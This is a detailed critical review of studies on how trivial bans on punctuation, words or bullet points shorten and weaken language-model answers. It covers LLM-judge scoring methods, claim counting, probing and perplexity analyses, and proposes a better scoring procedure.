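| Colon | −28.3% | −44.3% | −17.0% | −30.4% |
| Semicolon | −25.6% | −41.5% | −12.8% | −32.6% |
| The word "the" | −24.2% | −50.7% | −20.4% | −32.0% |
| Five linking words | −22.5% | −36.5% | −16.0% | −27.2% |
| Bullet points and lists | −16.8% | −18.4% | −2.8% | −15.4% |
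| Comma and colon | −31.7% | −71.1% | −35.1% | −41.2% |
| Comma, bullet points and lists | −26.6% | −51.0% | −10.9% | −26.7% |

Semicolons are easy to do without, yet Llama lost 25.6% when they were banned, compared with 31.0% when commas were banned. GPT-4o-mini lost slightly more under the semicolon ban than under the colon ban. Qwen and Mistral lost a little over half as much under the semicolon ban as under the comma ban. The later comparison of lost and unused ability covers what this implies about the cause.

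Banning bullet points and lists removes the most visible part of the usual format, but it lowered every model's score less than the other bans did. Mistral's score fell by only 2.8%, and its baseline win rate of 55% is close to chance. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same condition, Mistral's constrained answers scored 4.9% higher than its usual ones.

Adding the bullet ban to the comma ban made the loss smaller in all four models, which the paper doesn't discuss. Qwen's loss fell from 71.0% to 51.0%, and Mistral's from 23.5% to 10.9%. The number of restrictions alone therefore cannot predict the loss. The extra sentence asking for flowing paragraphs may have helped, but the experiment can't confirm this because it never includes that sentence without the bullet ban.

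Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the combined bans. Forbidding colons as well as commas hardly increased Llama's loss, and they take this as a sign of a "collapse floor", meaning that further bans do little more once a model has switched to its minimal mode. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini fit this description. Mistral doesn't, because its loss rose from 23.5% to 35.1% when colons were banned as well as commas. A floor also can't explain why the bullet ban brought the loss back down.

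### Whether the models obeyed

Compliance was generally high, with two clear exceptions. Llama avoided colons in 65.8% of its answers when they were banned, and Qwen avoided semicolons in 83.3%. Anyone repeating the test should also count how often the banned item appears in unconstrained answers, to see how much the ban removes.

Llama had trouble avoiding colons when the prompt forbade only colons, but when the prompt also forbade commas, it followed both rules in 98.3% of its answers. This shows that it can write without colons. The comma ban probably helped by leading it to drop the headings where it tends to use colons.

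The judged comparisons included answers that broke a ban. The authors argue that this makes their estimate of the loss conservative, because an answer that keeps its forbidden headings is more like the usual answer. This is plausible for the colon, and most other bans were broken too rarely to affect the estimate much.

### The same bans on other questions

To check that the effect didn't depend on their own 40 questions, the researchers repeated part of the test on MT-Bench, a standard set of 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, coding and mathematics. They used three bans (commas, "the" and bullet points) on Llama and Qwen, with GPT-4o as the judge. Llama lost 17.2%, with a baseline win rate of 74%, and Qwen lost 40.5%, with a baseline win rate of 89%.

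The authors describe these results as close to their main ones, but they compare them with figures from the other judge, averaged over all eight bans. GPT-4o's scores for the same three bans on the original questions average about −24% for Llama and −47% for Qwen. The effect is therefore somewhat weaker on MT-Bench, which makes sense if the original questions were unusually suited to long, formatted answers. The order of the bans stayed the same:

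| Banned item | Llama on MT-Bench | Qwen on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | −26% | −65% |
| The word "the" | −19% | −42% |
| Bullet points and lists | −5% | −12% |

Llama showed no loss on mathematics. Its constrained answers scored 3% higher than its usual ones, with a win rate at chance level. The paper attributes this to Llama's mathematical answers being short and formulaic and not using the templates that a ban disrupts, which would support the template explanation. Qwen, however, lost 51% on mathematics, which the paper attributes to a stronger dependence on templates. Because the template explanation can be made to fit both results, neither supports it much. A better test would first measure how much formatting each model uses in its mathematical answers and then predict the loss from that.

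Comprehensiveness is also an odd measure for mathematics, where a brief correct solution can be complete. We can't tell from the 51% fall whether Qwen got more problems wrong.

### What the second version added

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, tested four instruction-tuned models and three base models. The second version adds more models, blinded ratings by ten people, a count of how many individual claims survive a ban, the four workplace-style rules mentioned earlier, and a measure of how improbable the constrained answers are under a base model. These additions address some obvious objections to the first version, above all that the effect might appear only in a judge model's ratings.

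The second version is also worded a little more cautiously. It describes the study of the causes as diagnostic instead of as a "mechanistic analysis", but keeps the headline range of 14% to 48%.

As of early October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the experiment. The MT-Bench test is a useful check on whether the result depends on the choice of questions, but the same researchers ran it and used the same kind of judge.

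### A study in which bans improved the answers

A study from the same month found a benefit from banning words. Jehu-Appiah (2026), in *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, set out to confirm his earlier theory that removing a basic verb makes a model reason differently. He compared five conditions:

- no ban;
- a ban on every form of "to be", a style of English known as E-Prime;
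- a ban on every form of "to have";
- a longer prompt with advice on reasoning, such as checking assumptions, but no ban;
- a ban on 20 filler words, such as "very", "really" and "just".

He meant the filler-word ban as a control. Filler words play no part in an argument, so he expected banning them to have no effect, and he recorded that prediction before scoring the answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did not design a control condition, but their semicolon ban comes closest to one.

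The 130 questions had fixed answers, and most were multiple choice with four options. They covered syllogisms, causes, analogies, classification, confidence in a claim, ethical dilemmas and mathematics. Six models received each question four times in each condition, once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7, for a planned total of 15,600 trials.

Accuracy was higher in every condition than in the control, where it was 83.0%. It was 86.7% under the "to be" ban, 87.2% with the longer prompt, 88.4% under the "to have" ban and 89.7% under the filler-word ban. These figures include only answers that obeyed the rules. When answers that broke the rules were included, accuracy under the filler-word ban was still 89.0%.

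The average conceals large differences between models.

| Model | No ban | Filler-word ban | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 83.1% | +24.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 88.9% | +14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9% | 94.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 96.2% | +3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 90.3% | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 82.7% | −1.3 |

Jehu-Appiah writes that all six models improved under constraints, but in his own figures GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell under all three word bans and rose only with the longer prompt. The large gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro is uncertain, because fewer than half of its planned trials in either condition entered the comparison. The other five models still gained almost six points on average, so the overall result doesn't depend on Gemini.

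The gains also varied by task. The filler-word ban raised accuracy by 15 points on ethical dilemmas and by about 12 on questions about confidence, but it made almost no difference on syllogisms and mathematics, where the models already scored above 92%. The author's key determines which answers to the ethical dilemmas count as correct, so part of the improvement there may be closer agreement with his judgement.

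His explanation is that a ban pushes the model off its fluent default path and makes it attend more to the reasoning. He presents this as a hypothesis, formed after seeing the results. Much like template dependence, it assumes that a small ban disrupts a model's habits, but it predicts a benefit rather than a loss.

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. With filler words banned, answers were 5% to 25% shorter, depending on the task. In a small sample of 15 ethical dilemmas answered by Claude Sonnet 4, the average number of list items, bullets and bold headings fell from 23.8 to 12.6. These answers also drew on fewer ethical theories (1.7 on average, compared with 2.2), though more of them explained what was wrong with a rejected option. An answer that covers less can still reach the right choice, so it would score lower when judged for comprehensiveness but not when checked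 against an answer key.

Some of the shortening may come from another difference between the prompts. The appendix lists an instruction to focus on "accuracy and thoroughness" only for the control condition, which could have made the unconstrained answers longer.

The two studies also gave different instructions. Jehu-Appiah told every model to think step by step and show its reasoning, which already makes a very short answer less likely. His bans came with suggested replacements, but the comma ban did not. Removing every comma also often requires restructuring the sentence, while a writer can delete "very" and leave the rest unchanged.

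His study also shows that automatic compliance checks can flag answers that follow the rule. Of the 29 flagged violations he inspected, only eight were real. The program had counted "rather than" as the filler word "rather", for example. Correcting such errors removed 70% of the flags for the filler-word ban. He also found that harder questions led to more violations, so discarding the answers that break a rule can leave an easier set of questions. Reporting results both with and without those answers, as he did, shows how much discarding them changes the results.

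GPT-4o-mini is the only model that both studies tested with bans. Its comprehensiveness fell by 31% on the explanatory questions, while its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by 1.3 points under the filler-word ban, a drop small enough to be chance. The bans and the questions both differed, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Testing the filler-word ban on the 40 explanatory questions and the comma ban on the multiple-choice ones would separate their effects.

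## Scoring what a constrained answer has lost

GPT-4o-mini measured an average loss of 23.4% over the eight bans when it compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's constrained answers with its usual ones side by side, but a loss of 3.5% when it scored each answer alone. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call this gap a blind spot in standard evaluation, which mostly scores answers one at a time. But the larger figure could also exaggerate the loss.

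### Rating answers alone and side by side

In the paper's independent scoring, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 on informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and the score is the average of the four ratings. Llama's usual answers scored 8.54, and the averages under the eight bans ranged from 7.94 to 8.54. The bullet ban caused no loss on this measure, compared with a 12.9% loss in pairwise scoring.

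The proposed explanation is that an independent judge has no fuller answer to compare with, so it doesn't detect what is missing. In other studies too, independent scores bunch near the top. In *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for proposing hypotheses, 95% to 98% of the independent ratings in scientific domains were at least 4 out of 5. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers both separately and side by side. Separate scores on a scale of 0 to 100 tied in 59.8% of the pairs, while side-by-side judgements tied in 3.9% and led to better choices.

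*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimated how reliably one judge could rank different systems if it had unlimited questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the estimates were 0.95 to 0.99 for pairwise judging and 0.60 to 0.80 for scoring answers separately. These results strongly favor pairwise judging if the aim is a stable ranking. They are weaker evidence that it is unbiased, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent.

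The two prompts in the Llama comparison also differ in their instructions, as well as in how many answers the judge sees. The independent prompt has an instruction to ignore formatting. The pairwise prompt includes the instruction "be discriminating, use the full scale" and lists "structured explanation" as part of comprehensiveness. The 3.5% is an average over four criteria, including clarity, and a short answer can be perfectly clear.

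Including clarity in the average cannot explain the whole gap. If informativeness, depth and helpfulness had each fallen by 23.4% from 8.54 and clarity had risen to a perfect 10, the average would still have fallen by about 13%. The instruction to use the full scale is harder to rule out, since it could turn a modest difference into a large one. A cleaner experiment would use the same criteria and instructions both times and change only whether the judge sees the other answer.

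An answer's pairwise score also depends on the answer it is compared with. GPT-4o-mini gave Mistral's unconstrained answers an average of 8.15 beside answers written under the bullet ban, and 8.90 beside answers written without commas or colons. If the baseline were 8.15, the loss from banning commas and colons would be 25% instead of 31%. The percentages are therefore good for ranking bans and models, but they don't measure the share of content lost.

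Scoring each answer independently is closer to the user's experience, because a user normally sees only one answer. An operator who wants to know how much a rule lowers answer quality needs to compare answers written with and without it.

### Whether pairwise judges reward length and layout

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, argue against pairwise judging. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its facts. The preference flipped to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers in pairs, and in about 9% when it scored each answer separately. The figures for the elaborate style alone were almost the same.

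They also gave the judges answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. Judges comparing the answers in pairs declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of these cases, while judges scoring each answer separately gave identical scores in 85% to 93%.

The ties were correct here because the answers were equal by design, whereas in the GPT-5 study ties were often given despite real differences. Both results make sense if side-by-side judging amplifies any difference between answers, in substance or style. We therefore can't tell from pairwise scores alone how much of the 23.4% is lost substance.

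Tripathi and colleagues tested only Llama and Qwen models as judges, while Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and length bias seems to vary a good deal between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured it with padded answers, where a positive score means the judge prefers the longer version. Three judges scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude −0.12. When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) used a different measure on MT-Bench and found very little length bias in any of 21 judges. GPT-4o-mini had the most, at 0.010, though the study used only one rubric.

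Length bias is unlikely to be the main cause of the measured loss. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the losses were 18.2% for Mistral, 28.4% for Llama and 48.9% for Qwen, each slightly larger than with GPT-4o. If Sonnet 4.6 favours shorter answers, as *Judging the Judges* found Claude did, that bias would have made these losses look smaller.

A more serious concern is that the judges may be rewarding layout. GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured bold text in *From Lists to Emojis*, and the request for "structured explanation" encourages the same preference. However, the bullet ban lowers scores the least, when it should lower them the most if the judges were mainly rewarding layout. The prompt's wording may still add to every loss, because most of the bans turn a formatted answer into plain paragraphs.

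### What human raters found

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also asked ten people with graduate-level education in science and technical subjects to rate 960 pairs of answers, which covered all 40 questions and eight bans for three models. The raters saw the two answers in random order and didn't know that one had followed a ban. They scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The table shows how much lower the constrained answers scored.

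| Criterion | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic coverage | −14.3% | −22.5% | −41.4% |
| Comprehensiveness | −17.4% | −27.0% | −46.9% |
| Helpfulness | −17.1% | −27.4% | −43.7% |
| Correctness | −6.0% | −11.2% | −21.8% |
| Conciseness | −5.5% | −14.7% | −27.3% |
| Readability | −8.5% | −15.1% | −31.5% |

People found losses in comprehensiveness close to those the model judges found. The paper says that people consistently detected larger losses, which is true compared with GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o found the same loss for Mistral and a slightly larger one for Qwen. The agreement is good evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to model judges.

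The paper classes the first four criteria as information and the last two as surface quality, and reports that information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as surface quality. That calculation leaves out correctness, which fell far less than the other information criteria. With correctness included, the ratios are about 1.3 for Qwen, 1.5 for Llama and 2.0 for Mistral.

A preference for length could produce much the same difference between information and surface scores. A rater who mistakes length for thoroughness would mark a short answer down for comprehensiveness, but would have less reason to do so for conciseness or readability. The paper rules out this explanation on the assumption that a preference for length would have lowered both scores equally.

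The criteria also overlap. Under the instructions for conciseness, a short answer with little content is "empty, not concise", so lost content can lower a surface score too. This would make the reported ratios too small. The description of a highly comprehensive answer again includes "structured explanation", which could make the ratios too large.

The fall in correctness is surprising, because leaving things out doesn't make the rest false. The constrained answers may have contained more errors. But the rubric lists oversimplification as a fault and well-supported claims as a merit, so a brief answer could lose marks without containing a false statement. Raters may also have marked an answer down on every criterion once they disliked it. A count of errors would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

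The paper also doesn't say how many people rated each pair. The 5,760 ratings come to exactly six per pair, one for each criterion, which suggests that most pairs had a single rater. The paper gives a standard deviation between raters of 0.22 to 0.37 but no coefficient of agreement. If each pair had only one rater, the standard deviation can show how much the raters' averages differed, but not whether they agreed about the same answer.

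All the human ratings were pairwise. They support the model judges' pairwise figures, but they don't show whether a person who read a constrained answer on its own would have noticed a problem.

### Counting the claims that survive

Another approach is to count how many facts the constrained answer keeps. For eight of the questions, the researchers had GPT-4o break each unconstrained answer into separate claims, usually 11 to 20. GPT-4o then checked whether the constrained answer conveyed each claim, accepting paraphrases but rejecting partial matches. With three models and eight bans, this gave 192 pairs of answers and 3,355 checks. On average, the constrained answers conveyed 49.8% of the claims.

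| Model | Claims kept | Length kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 53.9% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% | 61.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.2% | 26.9% |

On average, the constrained answers kept 49.8% of their claims and 49.0% of their length. If the models had cut only padding, according to the paper, the answers would have become shorter but kept their claims. But results for individual models and constraints differed widely from these averages. Under the comma ban, Qwen kept 10.5% of its length and 33.9% of its claims, so its answers contained about three times as many of the original claims per word. Under the bullet ban, Mistral's answers were 5.5% longer than usual but kept only 59.2% of the claims.

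The paper presents the bullet ban as its clearest evidence that answers lose content even when they stay the same length. Ordinary variation between answers could also explain the result. Two answers of equal length to the same broad question will normally make different points. An answer about remote work might mention commuting costs one time and office rent the next. The count starts from a list of the points in one unconstrained answer, so every point missing from the constrained answer counts as a loss, even if a new point replaces it.

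The paper does not report how many claims two unconstrained answers to the same prompt share, so its measure lacks a baseline. If only 60% of the claims in one ordinary answer also appear in another, then an answer written under the ban that keeps 60% shows no loss on this measure.

Its own results suggest that the ceiling could be near 60%. GPT-4o-mini rated Mistral's answers under the bullet ban slightly higher than Mistral's usual ones, yet they kept 59.2% of the claims. Llama's answers kept between 55% and 62% under every ban, however much their length changed. Without bullets, they were 92.5% of their usual length and kept 59.1% of the claims, while without "the" they were 49.2% of that length and kept 59.9%. If the measure mainly reflected content lost with length, the answers cut by half should have kept fewer claims.

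If a second unconstrained answer would keep a share c of the claims and an answer written under the ban keeps a share s, the loss due to the ban is roughly 1 − s/c. The table shows this loss for three possible values of c.

| Model | Loss if c = 100% | Loss if c = 77% | Loss if c = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 30% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 25% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 62% | 50% | 36% |

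If the ceiling were 60%, Llama would have lost almost nothing and Mistral only a little, but Qwen would still have lost more than a third. Qwen's loss is therefore large for any plausible ceiling, while the estimates for Llama and Mistral depend heavily on the ceiling, which nobody has measured.

The value of 77% comes from a study of health advice. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put each of 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 several times and compared the clinical concepts in the answers, such as diagnoses, tests and referrals. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index J, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets. J averaged about 0.65 for GPT-5.3 and 0.62 for GPT-5.4. For two sets of equal size, the share of one that also appears in the other is 2J/(1 + J), which gives 79% and 76%.

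A diagnosis is coarser than a full factual claim, and coarse items recur more easily. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, found far less overlap when they gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. The median Jaccard index for the names in two reports was 0.12, which means that about 21% of the names in one report also appeared in the other. Countries and hacker groups recurred much more often than security products. The agent searches the web afresh each time, so its reports should vary more than a chatbot's answers, but the study still shows how much the ceiling depends on the kind of item.

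*Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) ran the same questions about a scientific paper eight times and found that answers varied more when a question asked for reasons than when it asked for a description. Many of the 40 test questions ask for explanations, which again suggests a ceiling well below 100%.

The count may also miss some real losses, because the extraction prompt allows no more than 20 claims and a 685-token answer may contain more. GPT-4o would then tend to list the main points, which a short summary is most likely to keep, and omit the examples and details that make an answer thorough. This could explain why Llama's short answers keep as many listed claims as its long ones, although raters find them clearly less comprehensive.

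### A scoring procedure

None of these measures is enough alone, but a tester can combine them with modest effort. For each question, the tester needs the constrained answer and several unconstrained ones. The following steps address the measures' main weaknesses.

1. Score each pair side by side in both orders, and score each answer alone. Use the same criteria for both, without the words "structured explanation", and repeat the pairwise judging on copies with the headings, bold text and list markers removed. If much of the loss disappears in those copies, it was mostly about layout. In *RankJudge* (2026), pairwise and independent scoring produced similar but not identical rankings of judge models (a rank correlation of 0.81), so it makes sense to report both. Scored examples in the prompt may improve the independent scores. With five examples and an average weighted by the judge's probabilities,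 separate scoring matched or beat pairwise judging on the three datasets in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025).

2. Put the unconstrained answers through the same process. In pairwise judging, one ordinary answer should beat another about half the time, and the spread around 50% shows how much is chance. In claim counting, this comparison gives the ceiling c. It also helps to check an answer against its own list of claims. The result should be close to 100%, and any shortfall comes from the matching. The list itself is somewhat unstable too. When *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracted claims from the same text three times, the lists had a Jaccard index of 0.79 to 0.89.

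3. Give more weight to claims that recur. The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004 for evaluating summaries, weights each piece of information by the number of reference summaries that contain it, as *Artemis* (2020) explains. With five unconstrained answers as references, a claim that appears in all five counts five times as much as a claim that appears in one. Losing a point that the model nearly always makes is better evidence of collapse than losing an optional example.

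4. Compare answers of similar length. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) does this in two ways. It restricts the comparison to answers within 25% of the baseline's length, or it uses a statistical model to estimate the win rate at equal length. Both are difficult when a ban shortens nearly every answer, as the comma ban does for Qwen, because few matched pairs remain. A better control is to ask for an unconstrained answer of the same length as the constrained one. If the two are equally good, the ban made the model write a normal short answer. If the constrained answer is worse, the ban did more than shorten it. A length-matched score should supplement the main result and not replace it, because an answer that omits half its content will naturally be shorter.

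5. Have people check a sample. At least two people should rate each pair so that the tester can report their agreement, and some raters should see only one answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a small set of human judgements to correct a model judge's win rate, and in its test on Chatbot Arena this set was 10% of the data.

The correction in the last step needs two rates from the human sample. Let a be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the unconstrained answer when people prefer it, and b the share in which it picks the constrained answer when people prefer that one. If the judge's baseline win rate is p, the corrected rate is

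(p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For example, with a at 95%, b at 60% and p at 78%, the corrected win rate is about 69%. The judge in this example favours the unconstrained answer too often, as a judge biased towards length or layout would. The correction becomes unstable as a + b approaches 1, because the judge's choices then barely correlate with what people prefer.

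## Telling lost ability from unused ability

Scoring can show that a constrained answer contains less, but not whether the model could have written more. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues believe it could have. They call response collapse a "planning failure", meaning that the model has the knowledge and can write under the ban, but gives a short answer when it gets the question and the ban together.

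They support this with four diagnostics: rewriting a full answer under the ban, predicting an answer's length from the model's internal state, comparing the opening tokens with and without the ban, and measuring how unlikely long constrained answers are.

### Rewriting a full answer under the ban

In two-pass generation, the model first answers freely and then rewrites that answer under the ban. The researchers tried this with ten questions and two bans. The table shows what share of the unconstrained answer's word count each method kept.

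| Model | Comma ban, one pass | Comma ban, two passes | "The" ban, one pass | "The" ban, two passes | Both bans, one pass | Both bans, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 100% | 46% | 92% | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% | 86% | 57% | 95% | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9% | 40% | 16% | 79% | 13% | 59% |

In the vaccine example, banning "the" cut Qwen's answer from 402 words to 55. But when Qwen rewrote the full answer under the same ban, it produced 323 words. The rewrite kept the seven numbered steps, the bold headings and the mention of dendritic cells, though some phrases were awkward, such as "prompting immune system to identify". So Qwen could write much more than 55 words without "the".

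The comma ban is harder for Qwen. Even when given a full answer to edit, it kept only 40% of the length, and the authors accept that some of this loss comes from a real limit on what the model can write.

The experiment doesn't show that the model could have composed the long answer unaided. To do that, the model must know the facts, phrase them without the banned item, and choose and organise them while obeying the ban. The free answer shows that it knows the facts, and the rewrite shows that it can phrase them without the banned item. But the rewrite doesn't test whether the model can choose and organise the facts under the ban, because it starts from an answer that already has its content and order. If the model cannot organise an answer while obeying the ban, that is arguably a lack of ability too.

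The second-pass prompt also included an instruction to keep the answer comprehensive, which the one-pass prompt lacked. That instruction alone may account for some of the recovery. A fairer comparison would add it to the one-pass prompt. If the model then wrote a full comma-free answer without a draft, we could be more confident that it had the ability but had not been using it.

The experiment also measures only length. A rewrite can be as long as the original but lose facts, or be as long because the model copied the original and left the commas in. The published compliance rates cover only the one-pass answers, so Llama's 100% under the comma ban is hard to interpret without a count of the commas in its rewrites. Anyone repeating the test should check compliance and count the surviving claims in both passes. Having the model also rewrite its answer with no ban would help show how much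 rewriting alone changes it.

### Predicting the length before the answer begins

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict some property, in this case the length of the coming answer. The researchers fit the weights on some prompts and test them on others, scoring the predictions with

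R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is an answer's actual length, ŷ the predicted length and ȳ the average length. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. Always guessing the average gives 0, and predictions worse than that give a negative value.

The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt for each of the 40 questions with no ban, with the comma ban and with the "the" ban. The best R² ranged from 0.51 for Mistral to 0.94 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a newer Alibaba model. Across five instruction-tuned models, those that lost more comprehensiveness tended to have a higher R² (correlation 0.92). They conclude that a short answer is already determined by the time the model finishes processing the prompt.

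Much of this result could follow from the design. A third of the prompts have no ban and lead to long answers, and the rest have a ban and lead to short ones. A probe that detects only which ban is present can therefore predict length fairly well. The paper doesn't calculate how well, but a rough estimate is easy to make. It needs the variance between the average lengths of the three versions, V_b, and the variance within each version, V_w:

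R² = V_b / (V_b + V_w)

Suppose unconstrained answers average 400 words and lengths within each version have a standard deviation of 100 words. Qwen kept 9% of its length under the comma ban and 16% under the "the" ban, so its averages would be 400, 36 and 64 words. The variance of these averages is about 27,400 and the variance within versions is 10,000, which gives an R² of 0.73. Mistral's averages would be 400, 184 and 228 words, with a variance of about 8,700 and an R² of 0.46.

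Answers that average 36 words can hardly vary by 100 words, so a standard deviation of a quarter of each average may be more realistic. The table compares both estimates with the published results. The two right-hand columns are illustrative calculations and don't come from the paper.

| Model | Published R² | Ban alone, deviation of 100 words | Ban alone, deviation of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
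| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The real deviations may be different, but this account gives the correct order of the models without assuming any planning. It also explains why R² rises with the loss, because a larger loss moves the averages further apart and so makes length easier to predict from the ban. The correlation of 0.92 is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects a cause.

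The results by layer support the same conclusion. For Qwen, the probe already reached 0.77 at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, and peaked at 0.93 halfway through. Llama started at 0.31 and Mistral at −0.20, and both also peaked halfway. The authors suggest that the early and middle layers turn the detection of a ban into a response strategy. But for Qwen, the probe could predict most of the variation it ever predicted from the first layer alone, as would be expected if it were mainly detecting the ban.

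A better way to use the same hidden states is to fit and test the probe within a single version, for example to predict which comma-free answers will be longer. Another is to fit it only on ordinary questions and apply it to questions with a ban. If it predicted short answers for a kind of prompt it had never seen, it would be picking up something like a general plan for length. Either way, all versions of a question should be in the same test group, so that the probe can't learn the length of an answer from another version of the same question.

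### What the base-model probes show

The same kind of probe gave negative R² values on two base models, −4.04 for Llama and −0.59 for Qwen. The paper presents this as evidence that instruction tuning creates the internal signal. However, it used only 30 examples from the base models, compared with 120 from the instruction-tuned ones. An R² of −4.04 means that the squared errors were about five times as large as those from always guessing the average, which can easily happen when a probe has thousands of weights and a few dozen examples. The paper describes the negative values as unambiguous regardless of sample size, but a small sample is a common cause of them.

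Other evidence suggests base models do carry information about answer length. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to predict answer length from the prompt's hidden states in four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The predictions correlated strongly with actual length in the tuned models, and positively but more weakly in the base models. Both results held when the researchers trained on one set of prompts and tested on another. They gave the base models worked examples with a marker at the end of each answer, so the setting was easier than a bare question. Still, instruction tuning seems to strengthen information the base models already have.

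These prompts contained no bans, and the length signal was again strongest in the middle layers. The halfway peak that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found is therefore probably a general feature of how models represent length.

Dong and colleagues leave open whether the model uses this information when it writes, since a probe can detect information that has no influence on the output. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, show how to test whether a model uses such information. They study questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where the car has to be there to be washed. Probes detected whether the requirement applied with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

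They then used activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt that stated the requirement outright, copied the hidden state of its last token, and inserted it into a run on the ordinary prompt. In Qwen3-14B, this shifted the log-odds towards the right answer by 6.4, which multiplies the odds by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, the shift was only −0.07. Both models contained the information, but inserting it at that point changed the answer only in Qwen3-14B. GPT-OSS-20B may use it at another layer or token.

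The same method would suit the comma ban. A researcher could copy the hidden state from the plain question into the run with the ban. A long answer that still avoided commas would be much better evidence of a planning failure than a high R². If the answer were long but full of commas, the patch would only have removed the effect of the ban.

### How early the answers part ways

The researchers also compared each model's next-token probabilities with and without a ban, for five questions and two bans. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which on their scale is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Over the first three tokens, it averaged 0.54 for Llama, 0.51 for Mistral and 0.46 for Qwen. By tokens 11 to 20, it was at least 0.90 for all three. The researchers conclude that the model commits to a different strategy within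 its first few tokens.

The later values mean little because once two answers differ by a word, each continues from its own text, and the next tokens will rarely match even if the content does. Two samples of the same unconstrained answer would soon diverge as well.

The first three tokens are more informative, but the test lacks a harmless instruction for comparison. An instruction such as "Use British spelling in your response" might also change the opening without making the answer worse. An answer can also move from a bold title to plain prose and still cover the topic well. The ban on bullet points and lists requires that change of format, and it causes a smaller loss than any other single ban. Qwen had the smallest early divergence of the three models but lost the most content, so the size of the early change doesn't predict the size of the loss.

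It remains plausible that the model commits to a format early in its answer. A rule against openers such as "Certainly!" also shortens Qwen's answers, although it restricts only the first few words. But that rule, too, is an instruction in the prompt, so the answers may be shorter because the opener is missing or because the model is reacting to the instruction.

### Whether the full answer is improbable text

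A model might also give a short answer because long text without commas is too unusual. The researchers tested this by measuring how predictable each answer was to the corresponding base model. Perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁))

where q is the question and r₁ to r_N are the tokens of the answer. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

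| Model | Unconstrained | One pass with a ban | Two passes with a ban | Ratio of two-pass to unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.54 |

For Llama and Mistral, the long constrained answers were only a little less predictable than ordinary ones. A model partway through such an answer should have little trouble continuing it, which is evidence against improbable wording as the main cause. For Qwen, the ratio was 1.80 under the "the" ban and 3.28 under the comma ban, where two passes also recovered the least. Unusual wording could well explain part of Qwen's loss.

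A ratio of 1.15 per token compounds over 400 tokens to make the whole answer about 10²⁴ times less probable. However, the base model's prompt in this test contained only the question, and adding the ban would make comma-free text more probable. A more direct test would give the instruction-tuned model both the question and the ban, and measure the probability it assigns to each token of the long answer.

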